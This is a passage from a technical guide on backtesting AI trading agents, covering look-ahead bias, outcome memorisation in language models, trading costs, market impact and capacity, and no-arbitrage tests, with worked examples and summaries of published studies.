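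Filling orders at the same day's close involves no such overlap, because the inputs end at the close and the return begins there. The agent gains only the overnight move to the next open, which the model can hardly predict for large, heavily traded companies. For thinly traded stocks, the same assumption can be a serious error, because it produced the false Sharpe ratios from stale prices.

Global normalization changes two constants per feature and applies them to every stock on every day, so it provides almost no information about which stock will do best tomorrow. The result doesn't extend to dividing each stock's price by that stock's own average over the whole file. A stock that trades at $20 in 2016 and averages $80 from 2010 to 2024 is very likely to rise, and the ratio of the two gives the model that information. The peer lists, like global normalization, are uninformative about direction,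 because they only show which stocks move together.

Zhang and colleagues test one error at a time, so their results don't show how errors combine. They also use a fixed set of companies, so survivorship bias may inflate even the Sharpe ratios from backtests with correct timing. This bias should distort the difference between the two backtests in each pair much less, because both use the same companies.

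### Cutting off the future

These results suggest testing the pipeline directly by deleting or scrambling all data after a chosen decision date, then rerunning every step from the raw data. The agent's scores for that date should not change. When Zhang and colleagues did this for the 2024 test year, the scores from the correct pipeline stayed the same, but those from centred windows changed a great deal.

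Detecting trades that are filled before the information behind them was available requires a separate version of the test. Zhang and colleagues replaced each day's high, low, close and volume with values known at the open. The Sharpe ratio of the backtest with same-day-open fills then fell by 35 points on the American data and 20 on the Chinese data, while that of the correct backtest changed only slightly.

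The delay test for stale prices also detects some look-ahead. Moving a same-day-open fill to the next morning removes its advantage entirely, but if a feature uses data from three days ahead, a one-day delay still leaves two days of false profit.

Neither test finds errors that are already in the raw file. Government agencies revise economic statistics for years, so a file with today's figure for growth in early 2016 contains a number that nobody had then. The row is dated 2016, so deleting later rows doesn't remove it. A file that lists only surviving companies passes both tests for the same reason.

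### A planted oracle

Statistical tests on the returns can't replace these checks. Gencay demonstrates this by deliberately giving a strategy a feature that holds tomorrow's return, which he calls an oracle. He ran this strategy through the same tests as the others, with a design window from 2017 to 2021 and an evaluation window from 2022 to 2025. One of the tests was the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, which estimates the probability that a strategy has real skill, allowing for the number of strategies tried.

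| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, design window | Sharpe ratio, evaluation window | Deflated Sharpe Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |
| Equal holdings of all stocks | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Momentum, bought and sold short | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Random positions | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.46 |

The oracle gets the highest possible score and does even better on the held-out years, where the same pipeline still supplies the next day's return. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio doesn't detect this because it tests only whether luck could explain the returns, and here the cause is future data. Gencay proposes letting the agent choose only from approved inputs that contain no future data.

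This is a proof by counterexample, and Gencay says it doesn't model the subtler timing errors that cause leaks in practice. Nobody would believe a Sharpe ratio of 35. Believable leaks are much weaker. Suppose a leak gives the agent a signal whose correlation with each stock's next-day return is only 0.005. If the agent sizes its positions in proportion to the signal, its daily Sharpe ratio on one stock is about 0.005. With 400 stocks whose returns are independent, the annual ratio is

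0.005 × √400 × √252 ≈ 1.6

Real stocks move together, so the actual figure would be lower unless the agent hedged the common movement. Still, a leak too small to see in any single stock can produce a ratio high enough to attract investors. The oracle experiment doesn't show how often statistical tests would reject such a strategy. But the Deflated Sharpe Ratio depends only on the returns and the number of trials, so it can't distinguish this strategy from one that earned the same returns through skill.

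### Two cases from published research

Peer reviewers have also missed look-ahead. *Too Good to Be True*, by Duarte, Jones and colleagues, re-examined three influential papers on options trading. *When Research Promises the Impossible, Investors Pay the Price*, published by Rice Business, where one of the researchers works, describes a strategy with an average return of more than 3 percent a day. The strategy chose its options at the start of the day, using a filter that depended on each option's average price over that whole day.

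Filters like this can create profit in a backtest even though their purpose is to remove bad data. In an invented example, two options each cost $1.00 in the morning. One rises to $1.80 and averages $1.40 over the day, and the other falls to $0.20 and averages $0.60. A rule that drops options with an average price below $1.00 keeps only the winner, which raises the average return from zero to 80 percent.

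LeCompte's *Look-ahead Bias in Option Trading Backtests* gives figures from a 2023 draft of the research. When the backtests used only information available at the time, one strategy's average monthly return before costs fell from 2.27 percent to 0.10 percent, and another's fell from 1.52 percent to 0.19 percent. Readers of the original papers had little chance of noticing the look-ahead bias. According to Rice Business, Duarte and colleagues had to try 190 procedures to work out how one paper had selected its sample.

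A mismatch in when prices were recorded can be even harder to see. In *Better Opt Out*, Honarvar and Howard (2025) found that signals using option prices to predict stock returns contained look-ahead because the data recorded the two prices at different times. If the option quote comes a few minutes after the stock price at which the backtest trades, it may reflect news that the stock price does not.

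The other case started with a coding mistake. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023) reported in *Pockets of Predictability* that American stock returns are predictable only during certain periods, or pockets. Their method forecasts the market return each day, then checks whether recent forecasts have beaten a simple historical average. If they have, the day belongs to a pocket and the investor acts on the forecast.

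Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024), in a replication also called *Pockets of Predictability*, found that the code for this check averaged over days both before and after the decision. This can make a worthless forecast look accurate. A forecast of the market's direction that is no better than a coin flip is right half the time. But if we select only the days for which it was right at least twice across the day before, the day itself and the day after, it is right on 75 percent of the selected days. If we select days using the three previous days instead, the figure returns to 50 percent. The real code averaged over a much longer window, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

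Cakici and colleagues say that correcting the code invalidates most of the original conclusions. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024), in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, acknowledge the error. They had compiled an old version of a function under a name that suggested it used only past data. They point out that the error did not affect the forecasts, so pockets of predictability may exist even if their original method could not find them in real time.

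They also propose a fix that shrinks each forecast two-thirds of the way towards zero and ignores pockets shorter than 21 trading days. With these changes they recover their main conclusions, and they report that other amounts of shrinkage work too. But they chose the new method after seeing the old one fail on the same data, so it is another trial and weaker evidence than a first attempt. For one of their predictors, only 11 of the 54 pockets pass their own test for chance. In a follow-up, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) find that this predictability has declined in recent decades and that the gains depend heavily on trading costs.

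### Language models that have memorized the outcome

A developer can find all of these errors by inspecting the data and the code. Language models add another error that this inspection won't reveal, because the future information is in the model's parameters. Their training text comes from the internet up to a date called the training cutoff, and text from 2021 describes what stocks did in 2020. Even if a backtest supplies only correctly dated news from 2020, the parameters may still contain the outcome.

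On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318 percent. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the language model Llama 3.3 only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the jump. When asked whether the stock rose or fell, the model assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. A backtest that gives this model the Kodak headline and counts a positive answer as a good forecast may be measuring only the model's memory of the price jump.

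In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found the same thing in economic statistics. They asked GPT-4o for past values, giving it only the name of the series and the date. Its average error on the unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points for dates before its October 2023 knowledge cutoff and 0.26 points for later dates.

Knowledge of later events can also distort tasks other than forecasting. A model trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis may call the tone of a 2007 article about housing worrying when a reader at the time would have called it optimistic. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Counting words or extracting a reported number usually passes this test, but judging risk, tone or importance does not.

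Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably stop it from using them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked, for each quarter, whether economic growth would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent for quarters between then and its actual training cutoff. After the training cutoff, it was right only 40 percent of the time, probably two of about five quarters. In *ExAnte*, a benchmark that includes stock prediction, models also frequently used later knowledge despite explicit cutoff dates.

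Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove more generally that if a model has seen the outcomes, its answers can't show how well it would have forecast without that knowledge. A correct answer could come from skill or memory. Even a wrong answer is ambiguous, since the model may be imitating what forecasters believed at the time.

### Tests for memory

Gao and colleagues turned the Kodak question into a statistical test. For each company and date, they ask the model whether the stock went up or down and allow it to answer "unknown". Their measure of recall is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down". They then fit

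next-day return = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall) + error

where the forecast comes from a separate question containing the news headline. If d is positive, the forecasts work better where the model recalls more, which points to memory. In their data, a forecast one step more positive goes with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in recall adds 0.067 points to that effect, or about a third. In a second application, predicting companies' investment from earnings calls, it adds about 12 percent.

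Recall falls almost to zero right after the model's cutoff in December 2023, which is good evidence that the measure captures training data. The extra effect d also becomes insignificant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because recall varies too little after the cutoff to estimate d precisely. Before the cutoff, d may be positive partly because dramatic news is both easier to memorize and easier to interpret. The test also requires access to the model's word probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

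A developer can instead alter the facts and see whether the answer changes. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Profit Mirage* with five trading agents built on GPT-4o. They removed or changed major events, replaced price histories with averages or random series, and altered financial indicators. Between 69 and 82 percent of the predictions stayed the same. This shows that the predictions depended little on the agents' inputs, but memory is only one possible reason, since an agent that always answers "buy" would keep 100 percent of its predictions without remembering anything.

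Another approach is to mask the names, dates and numbers in the text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements of earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. The model named Apple, Meta and Microsoft correctly every time. It also identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and the quarter and year of the call, from remarks about production delays, a large order and a change in tax law.

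Masking has failed if the model identifies the company. Even if it doesn't, it may still recognize the industry or the year and recall how the market did. Masking also removes useful information. Once "earnings per share increased 40 percent" becomes "increased number_f percent", neither a person nor a model can tell a boom from a slight improvement. A model that forecasts badly from masked text may be unable to recall the outcome, or it may lack the facts it needed.

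The evidence is mixed on how much masking weakens predictions. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite one study in which masked text predicted returns about as well as the original, and another in which anonymous headlines did better than the originals even within the training period. The second study attributes this to the model's general knowledge about a company, which can distract it from the news.

### Comparing results before and after the cutoff

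Testing only on data from after the model's cutoff avoids the problem, as long as the stated cutoff is accurate. Li and colleagues ran their five agents on stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index in two half-year periods, one in 2021 and the other in late 2024, which was after GPT-4o's cutoff. The market rose by about 13 percent in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 percent lower in the second.

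They describe the returns as collapsing to a statistical zero, but a fall of 51 to 62 percent still leaves a sizeable Sharpe ratio. Over only six months, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.4, and the standard error of the difference between two such periods is about 2, so a fall from 3 to 1.3 would be within ordinary chance. The ratios of all five agents fell together, but the agents used the same language model on the same stocks in the same months, so their results are not independent.

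*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) makes a similar comparison and adds simple trading rules, which can't have memorized anything. It also includes Pitinf, a family of commercial models with an effective cutoff of January 2020, before both test periods. The table shows returns minus those from buying and holding the same stocks, in percentage points.

| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
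|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Hold stocks above their recent trend | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
| Random positions | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

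The standard models fell by 15 to 22 points and Pitinf-Large did not, which is the pattern memorization would produce. But random positions fell by 10 points and another simple rule rose by 10, so market conditions alone can cause changes more than half the size of some of the models' declines. The test used Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla, and anyone choosing stocks in 2026 would know that these five companies had done well. Benhenda presents the work as a proof of concept and calls for tests on more stocks and periods.

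Longer tests would be more conclusive, but even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about eight years of data, and no current language model has a cutoff that old. Each new release usually moves the cutoff forward, so the wait for enough data begins again. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of reporting a long backtest as the main result and a short period after the cutoff as a check. If that period is too short to reveal a difference, finding none doesn't rule out that the model relied on memory in the backtest.

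### Models trained only on past text

Researchers can get a longer test by training a model only on text from before a chosen date and testing it on the years that follow. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* reports that portfolios built from such models' numerical representations of text earned positive Sharpe ratios close to those from models trained without a date limit. Later text seems to have added little in that task. This finding contrasts with the large declines among trading agents and supports the view of Gao and colleagues that the size of the bias depends on the task, the model and the prompt.

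These models are expensive to train and usually much smaller than the ones that run trading agents. They came close to open models of similar size on general language tests, but a gap remained on several tasks. A poor result may therefore come from using a weaker model rather than from the loss of memorized outcomes. These models also exclude later information only if the dates on their training text are accurate. A web page dated 2015 can include information its owner added in 2020.

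*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) proposes a way to suppress the memory while the model is running, which avoids the expense of retraining. It adapts a technique that compares the model's answers with and without the supplied text and favours what the text adds. But the outcome remains in the model's parameters, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a developer who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether information has been removed from the model or has just stopped appearing in its answers.

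*Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for research with these models, argues more hopefully that economists can manage the leak by choosing the model and research design carefully. For a trading agent, this means fixing the model version, recording its training cutoff, and counting only trades made after that date as evidence of forecasting skill. Developers can also limit the language model to tasks such as extracting reported numbers and leave the forecast to a separate model trained on correctly dated data.

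## Charging the costs of trading

Even if a backtest uses obtainable prices and correctly dated information, its profit may disappear once the agent pays to trade. For example, if an agent's purchases and sales together equal its capital every trading day, a cost of 5 basis points takes 12.6 percent of that capital a year.

### What a trade costs

A commission is a fee paid to a broker or an exchange. The spread is the gap between the bid and the ask. If a stock has a bid of $49.98 and an ask of $50.02, an agent that buys at the ask pays 2 cents, or 4 basis points, more than the midpoint, and loses another 2 cents when it sells at the bid. A backtest that fills orders at the midpoint should therefore charge half the spread on every trade. If a backtest already buys at the ask and sells at the bid, charging the spread again would count it twice.

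Market impact is the price movement against the trader that the trader's own order causes. A large order uses up the shares on offer at the best price and has to take worse ones, and other traders move their quotes when they notice the demand. A common empirical rule, the square-root rule, puts the size of this movement at

I = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here I is the expected price change as a fraction of the price, Q is the number of shares in the order, V is the number that normally trade in a day, σ is the standard deviation of the stock's daily return, and Y is a constant, usually near 1, that researchers estimate from past orders. If Y is 1, σ is 2 percent, and the order is 1 percent of daily volume, the price moves by about 0.2 percent, or 20 basis points. An order four times as large moves it by 40 basis points. The agent doesn't pay the full movement on every share, because the first shares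 fill before the price has moved far. If the price follows the same rule while the order fills, the agent pays an average of two-thirds of the full movement per share, or about 13 basis points for the smaller order.

The rule works less well for tiny orders, where the spread matters more, and for orders close to a full day's volume, for which there is little data. Under some impact models, an agent can also make false profits by moving the price with its own trades, a problem the no-arbitrage checks address.

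Many backtests use one allowance, called slippage, for the spread, the impact and any price change between the decision and the fill.

A short seller also pays the lender of the shares a borrowing fee for as long as the position is open. For most large companies the fee is a fraction of a percent a year, but for shares in short supply it can exceed 20 percent. At 20 percent, a short position costs about 5.5 basis points per calendar day even if the agent never trades. Sometimes nobody will lend the shares, so a backtest that shorts whatever the model ranks lowest may include trades the agent could not have made.

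Funding is the cost of financing a position, such as the interest on a loan used to buy shares. Perpetual futures are contracts, mostly on cryptocurrencies, that track a price and never expire. For these contracts, funding is a periodic payment between holders on opposite sides, often made every eight hours, meant to keep the contract close to the price it tracks. A rate of 0.01 percent per eight hours comes to about 11 percent of the position's full value a year. An agent with positions worth five times its capital would pay or receive about 55 percent of its capital a year, depending on which side it held.

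Deng (2025), in *AutoQuant*, a system for tuning strategies on perpetual futures, calculates the return over each four-hour period as

net return = gross return − fees − slippage − funding

Fees and slippage depend on how much the position changes, while funding depends on its size. Deng found that strategies on these contracts looked substantially better in backtests with no costs, or with fees alone, than in backtests with all three.

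### Net return and the break-even cost

For a strategy with negligible holding costs, the calculation is short:

net return = gross return − turnover × cost per unit traded

Turnover is the value of all purchases and sales divided by capital. An agent with $100 that sells $50 of one stock and buys $50 of another has a turnover of 1. Setting the net return to zero gives the break-even cost:

break-even cost = gross return / turnover

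For example, a strategy might earn 0.10 percent a day before costs, with a standard deviation of 1 percent and a turnover of 1 a day. If cash pays no interest, its annual Sharpe ratio before costs is 0.10 × √252, or about 1.6. Its break-even cost is 10 basis points.

| Cost per unit traded | Net return per day | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 basis points | 0.10 percent | 1.6 |
| 5 basis points | 0.05 percent | 0.8 |
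| 10 basis points | 0 | 0 |
| 15 basis points | −0.05 percent | −0.8 |

Costs lower the average return but hardly change the standard deviation of returns, so the Sharpe ratio falls linearly as costs rise. A cost of half the break-even value halves the ratio.

The break-even cost is only as precise as the average return used to calculate it. If the backtest covers four years, the standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.5. The break-even cost of 10 basis points then has a standard error of about 3 basis points, so any value from 4 to 16 is consistent with the data. An owner who expects to pay 5 basis points can't be confident that this strategy makes money.

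Conventions for turnover and cost differ between studies. Some authors count purchases and sales separately, as here, while others divide the total by two. Some state the cost of a single trade, while others state the cost of a round trip (a purchase and the later sale). A developer who combines a halved turnover with the cost of a single trade will charge the strategy only half of its trading costs.

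### How a correct forecast loses money

Developers often train a model to predict only whether a price will rise or fall. The training objective then treats a correct forecast of a 0.01 percent rise the same as a correct forecast of a 5 percent rise. If all moves have the same size m, the model is right a fraction p of the time, and a round trip costs C, the average profit per trade is

(2p − 1) × m − C

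and the model breaks even when p = ½ + C / (2m). Suppose a round trip costs 0.1 percent. The model needs to be right 51 percent of the time if prices move by 5 percent, 55 percent if they move by 1 percent, and 75 percent if they move by 0.2 percent. If prices move by less than 0.1 percent, even perfect forecasts lose money.

When price moves differ in size, a model can be right most of the time and still lose money, even before costs. For example, nine correct forecasts of 0.05 percent moves earn 0.45 percent in total, but one wrong forecast of a 1 percent move loses 1 percent.

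*The Red Queen's Trap* (Chen, 2025) describes Galaxy Empire, a population of 500 cryptocurrency trading agents that received signals from neural networks. Training rewarded the networks for predicting direction, and they learned to predict moves of about 0.05 percent. A round trip cost 0.08 percent in fees, so a correct forecast lost about 0.03 percent before slippage. The rule for selecting agents similarly ignored the size of gains. Each agent had a limited lifespan, and any profitable trade extended it by 30 seconds.

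According to Chen, the networks predicted direction correctly 51.2 percent of the time but needed about 55 percent to cover costs. The 55 percent assumes gains and losses of 1 percent and a cost of 0.1 percent, as in the calculation above. For the 0.05 percent moves, even perfect predictions would not have covered the cost.

Galaxy Empire is weak evidence about trading agents in general. It comes from a single author and one 4.5-hour run, which Chen describes both as live and as a simulation. The system showed annual returns above 300 percent in validation, then lost more than 70 percent of its capital. Trading costs were only one cause of the loss. The agents also ended up with nearly identical leveraged positions that collapsed together, and the system kept refilling the accounts of bankrupt agents. Chen doesn't break down the loss by cause.

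A model that forecasts the size of each move can still do worse after costs than a less accurate one. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (Wright, 2026) explains that small changes in a forecast's confidence can cause large changes in trading. An overconfident model takes larger positions and reverses them more often, which can cost more than its extra accuracy earns. In a test on stock-index futures during a falling market, Wright adjusted the forecasts according to their effect on decisions after costs. The Sharpe ratio improved from −3.62 to −2.29, so the adjustment reduced the losses but didn't produce a profit.

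A simple precaution is to trade only when the predicted move exceeds the cost of a round trip. Developers can also include that cost in the training objective.

### How capital changes the answer

Commissions and spreads cost about the same fraction of a small trade as of a moderately larger one, but market impact costs a larger fraction as orders grow. Forecasts that make money for a small account can therefore lose money for a large one.

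Suppose the strategy with a gross return of 0.10 percent a day spreads its trades equally over 100 stocks. Each stock has a daily trading volume of $100 million and a daily standard deviation of 2 percent. Commissions and half the spread together cost 2 basis points, and Y is 1. The table adds the average impact from the square-root rule to that cost.

| Capital | Impact, basis points | Total cost, basis points | Annual Sharpe ratio | Average profit per day |
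|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.06 | $670 |
| $10 million | 4.2 | 6.2 | 0.60 | $3,800 |
| $16 million | 5.3 | 7.3 | 0.42 | $4,300 |
| $36 million | 8.0 | 10.0 | 0 | $0 |
| $100 million | 13.3 | 15.3 | −0.85 | −$53,000 |

A strategy's capacity is the amount of capital it can use before impact cancels the benefit of adding more. Here, dollar profit is highest at $16 million. Under the square-root rule, that maximum always comes at four-ninths of the capital at which profit falls to zero. At the maximum, impact takes two-thirds of the return left after commissions and the spread.

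Capacity is proportional to the stocks' trading volume. If each stock traded only $1 million a day, with everything else the same, the strategy would stop making money at $360,000 instead of $36 million. In practice it would stop at an even smaller amount, because thinly traded stocks also have wider spreads.

Some developers limit each order to a fixed share of a stock's daily volume. Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, does this when testing language models that trade on company news. The sample includes stocks with as little as $50,000 in daily volume, where a 1 percent limit would allow an order of only $500. This limit prevents impossible trades, but the agent still needs to pay a realistic price for the remaining trades. Kirtac's main cost assumption is 5 basis points, yet the sample includes stocks with spreads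 of up to 20 percent, half of which is 1,000 basis points.

Kirtac weights the portfolio by company value, which keeps most of the money out of such stocks. Kirtac also reports that the best model stayed profitable under stricter assumptions about cost and capacity. A more direct test would charge each stock its own spread.

### Two recent tests at several cost levels

TradingMoE is a language model with added modules that specialize in different market conditions. Each day it picks up to five of 33 American stocks to buy or short. *TradingMoE* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a return of 49 percent and a Sharpe ratio of 5.1 over 138 trading days in 2023, after a cost of 5 basis points per unit traded. The model's turnover was about 1.3 a day.

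Zhou and colleagues then varied the trading cost from 0 to 50 basis points. TradingMoE broke even at about 28 basis points, while the two strongest baselines, LightGBM and the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro, broke even at 13 to 14. At 10 basis points, TradingMoE still earned 36 percent, more than any baseline earned with no costs. Unlike the Galaxy Empire networks, TradingMoE learned from examples that took account of the size of each move. In these examples, they labelled moves below 0.2 percent "hold" and assigned larger positions to larger moves.

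The break-even figure is probably too high because the simulator undercounts trades. It credits each position only with the return from the day's open to its close, so the agent must sell everything at the close. But it charges only for the difference between one day's target positions and the next day's. If the agent puts 20 percent of its capital in Nvidia on both Monday and Tuesday, it pays no trading costs on Tuesday, even though it would have had to sell at Monday's close and buy again at Tuesday's open.

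Since positions can't exceed the agent's capital, the correct turnover is between 1.3 and 2 a day. That puts the break-even cost between 18 and 28 basis points, still higher than the baselines'. The simulation also leaves out borrowing fees and slippage beyond the 5 basis points. Breaking even is a low standard for someone who could have bought an index fund. The Nasdaq index rose 11 percent over the same period, and based on the reported return and turnover, TradingMoE would only have matched that gain at a cost of about 21 basis points.

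A strategy that performs well after high trading costs may still benefit from look-ahead, as the tests by Zhang and colleagues showed. TradingMoE's main stock test may have this problem, because the underlying language model came out in March 2026 and may have learned what happened in 2023. Zhou and colleagues also simulated trading on new data from April to June 2026, and TradingMoE again beat the selected baselines, but three months is a short record.

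In *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026), Peng and Wang test a slower strategy over a much longer period. They forecast monthly returns of American stocks with residual networks, which are neural networks with shortcuts that carry information past a layer unchanged, so each added layer has to learn only a correction. Every month from 1987 to 2023, the strategy bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest.

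Monthly turnover was about 2.6, so trading costs of 10 basis points reduced monthly returns by 0.26 percentage points, and costs of 50 basis points reduced them by 1.3. For residual networks with six to ten layers, the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.94 without costs to 1.78 at 10 basis points and 1.16 at 50. For ordinary networks of the same depth, it fell from 1.47 to 1.30 and 0.61. The residual networks' lead widened even though both kinds traded about equally often. The ordinary networks had less volatile returns, so the same loss in average return reduced their Sharpe ratios more.

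The next table gives break-even costs calculated from the reported returns and turnover, using the turnover that Zhou and colleagues charged.

| Strategy | Turnover | Average return before costs | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TradingMoE | 1.3 a day | 0.36 percent a day | 28 basis points |
| LightGBM | 1.5 a day | 0.20 percent a day | 14 basis points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.05 a day | 0.15 percent a day | 14 basis points |
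| Residual networks, 11 to 20 layers | 2.6 a month | 3.5 percent a month | 134 basis points |
| Ordinary networks, 11 to 20 layers | 2.6 a month | 1.3 percent a month | 51 basis points |

The residual networks earned much of their apparently large margin when trading was expensive. Their average return was 5.6 percent a month from 1991 to 2001 and 1.7 percent from mid-2009 to early 2020. Until 1997, American exchanges quoted most shares in eighths of a dollar, so a $20 stock had a spread of at least 62 basis points, and a buyer paid half of that before any commission or impact. In the later period, a cost of 50 basis points would have left about 0.4 percent a month if turnover was the same. One fixed cost for all 37 years is probably too low for the early years and may be too high for the recent ones.

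The strategy also earned more from smaller companies. When Peng and Wang removed the largest fifth of stocks, the Sharpe ratio of the deepest residual networks rose from 2.07 to 2.78. Removing the smallest fifth lowered it to 1.87. These ratios exclude trading costs. Smaller companies are more expensive to trade, so charging every stock the same cost makes the strategy look better than charging each stock its own cost would.

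### Earlier studies of returns after costs

Fischer and Krauss (2018), in *Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions*, trained a neural network to pick S&P 500 stocks each day. From 1992 to 2015 it earned 0.46 percent a day before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 5.8. A charge of 5 basis points per trade reduced the return to 0.26 percent a day, because the strategy closed and reopened both its long and its short positions daily. From 2010 onward, its profit after costs fluctuated around zero, which can't be seen from the average for the whole period.

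Novy-Marx and Velikov (2016), in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and Their Trading Costs*, studied simpler stock-picking rules. Most rules with a monthly turnover below 50 percent, measured on one side of the portfolio, stayed profitable after costs when designed to trade less. Few rules with higher turnover did. The most effective simple method was to set a stricter standard for buying a stock than for keeping it. For example, an agent might buy a stock when it enters the top 10 percent of the ranking and sell it only when it falls out of the top 20 percent.

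Machine learning can make the problem worse by finding patterns in the stocks that are hardest to trade. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, found that the profits of deep-learning strategies fell considerably without very small or financially distressed companies, and that reasonable trading costs reduced them further. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, found that models that ignore costs rely too heavily on short-lived signals in small stocks and earn poor net returns. Portfolios based on machine-learning forecasts did much better when they took trading costs into account.

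### Large institutions may pay much less

The strongest evidence that academic studies overstate trading costs comes from a large investment manager's own trades. *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2012) analysed nearly $1 trillion of these trades in 19 developed stock markets from 1998 to 2011. The manager paid less than a tenth of earlier studies' estimates. On that basis, several well-known strategies could hold more than ten times as much money as researchers had thought.

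One reason for the difference is that a large manager can divide an order into small pieces and wait for other traders to accept its prices, while many academic estimates assume an investor who trades immediately. The manager could also avoid trades that looked expensive, so its average cost may understate what an agent that has to follow every signal would pay.

An agent whose forecast expires within a day can't wait long for a better price. Frazzini and colleagues found that trading costs constrained short-term reversal, which trades often, more than any other strategy they studied. Their results are evidence that costs are low for a patient institution trading large stocks, but they are much weaker evidence about the costs of a daily trading agent run by someone without the same equipment or experience.

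### Choosing a range of costs

Trading costs depend on the trader, the asset and the day, so a developer should choose a range of costs before seeing any results and test the agent across that range. The developer starts with each asset's spread at the time of day when the agent trades. Spreads are often wider at the open than at midday, and they widen in turbulent markets, when many agents trade most. The developer then adds the broker's actual commission, the market impact at the planned amount of capital, and the costs of holding positions.

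For the example strategy with $10 million, a favourable case might keep the 2 basis points for commission and spread and set Y to 0.5. A middle case might set Y to 1, and an unfavourable case might double the fixed cost to 4 basis points and set Y to 1.5. The total costs are then 4.1, 6.2 and 10.3 basis points, which give Sharpe ratios of 0.94, 0.60 and −0.05. The strategy is therefore promising only for someone who can show that their trading costs are low.

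To select strategies, Deng's AutoQuant tests each candidate with three levels of fees (3, 4 and 6 basis points) and three levels of funding, which gives nine combinations. In the Bitcoin tests, it rejects any candidate whose average monthly return is negative in even one combination. It also rejects candidates that change positions too often. The range of costs doesn't include market impact, so it suits the small accounts Deng simulates but would be too narrow for a large fund.

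The assumed cost of trading can change which strategy looks best. Suppose a fast agent earns 0.10 percent a day before costs with a daily turnover of 1, and a slower agent earns 0.06 percent with a turnover of 0.2. If their returns are equally volatile, the fast agent has the higher Sharpe ratio only if trading costs less than 5 basis points. At 10 basis points, the fast agent earns nothing, while the slower one keeps two-thirds of its gross return.

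## Checking for profits that break no-arbitrage

A profit that remains after realistic costs can still come from prices that could not coexist in a real market. The risk is greatest when a learned model generates the simulator's prices, because small errors in related prices can combine to create a riskless profit.

### Arbitrage, statistical arbitrage and a high Sharpe ratio

Let V₀ be the cost of a portfolio today and V_T its value at a later date T. The portfolio is an arbitrage if

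V₀ ≤ 0, V_T ≥ 0 in every possible outcome, and V_T > 0 with some probability

A portfolio that pays its owner today and is worth nothing later is also an arbitrage, since the owner can keep the cash. An arbitrage cannot have any chance of loss, so a free trade that wins 999 times in 1,000 and loses once is not an arbitrage.

Traders use "statistical arbitrage" loosely for strategies that bet on many small mispricings at once, such as the hourly strategy that Press simulated. Hogan, Jarrow and colleagues (2004) defined the term exactly in *Testing market efficiency using statistical arbitrage with applications to momentum and value strategies*. Under their definition, the strategy starts with no money. Over a long enough time, its expected profit must be positive, its probability of a loss must fall to zero, and the variance of its accumulated profit, divided by the time elapsed, must also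 fall to zero.

The definition would be far too broad without the variance condition. If a strategy has a constant annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and independent, normally distributed profits, its chance of being behind is 16 percent after one year, 2.3 percent after four and 0.13 percent after nine. With any positive ratio, this chance eventually approaches zero, even for a strategy that borrows money to hold stocks for their risk premium. Such a strategy fails the variance condition because the variance of its accumulated profit grows in proportion to time.

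To test for statistical arbitrage, Hogan and colleagues model the profit in period i as

profit = μ × i^θ + σ × i^λ × random noise

In the simplest version, θ is zero and the strategy qualifies if μ is positive and λ is negative, meaning it makes money on average and its profits become steadier over time. The researchers found evidence of statistical arbitrage in momentum and value strategies, even after adjusting for trading costs. *An improved test for statistical arbitrage* (Jarrow, Teo and colleagues, 2012) replaced the variance condition with one that considers only losing periods, so erratic gains don't disqualify a strategy.

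These tests need long records, since a few years of returns contain little information about whether volatility is shrinking. They also take the returns as given, so a simulator error that adds a steady profit every day would help a strategy pass.

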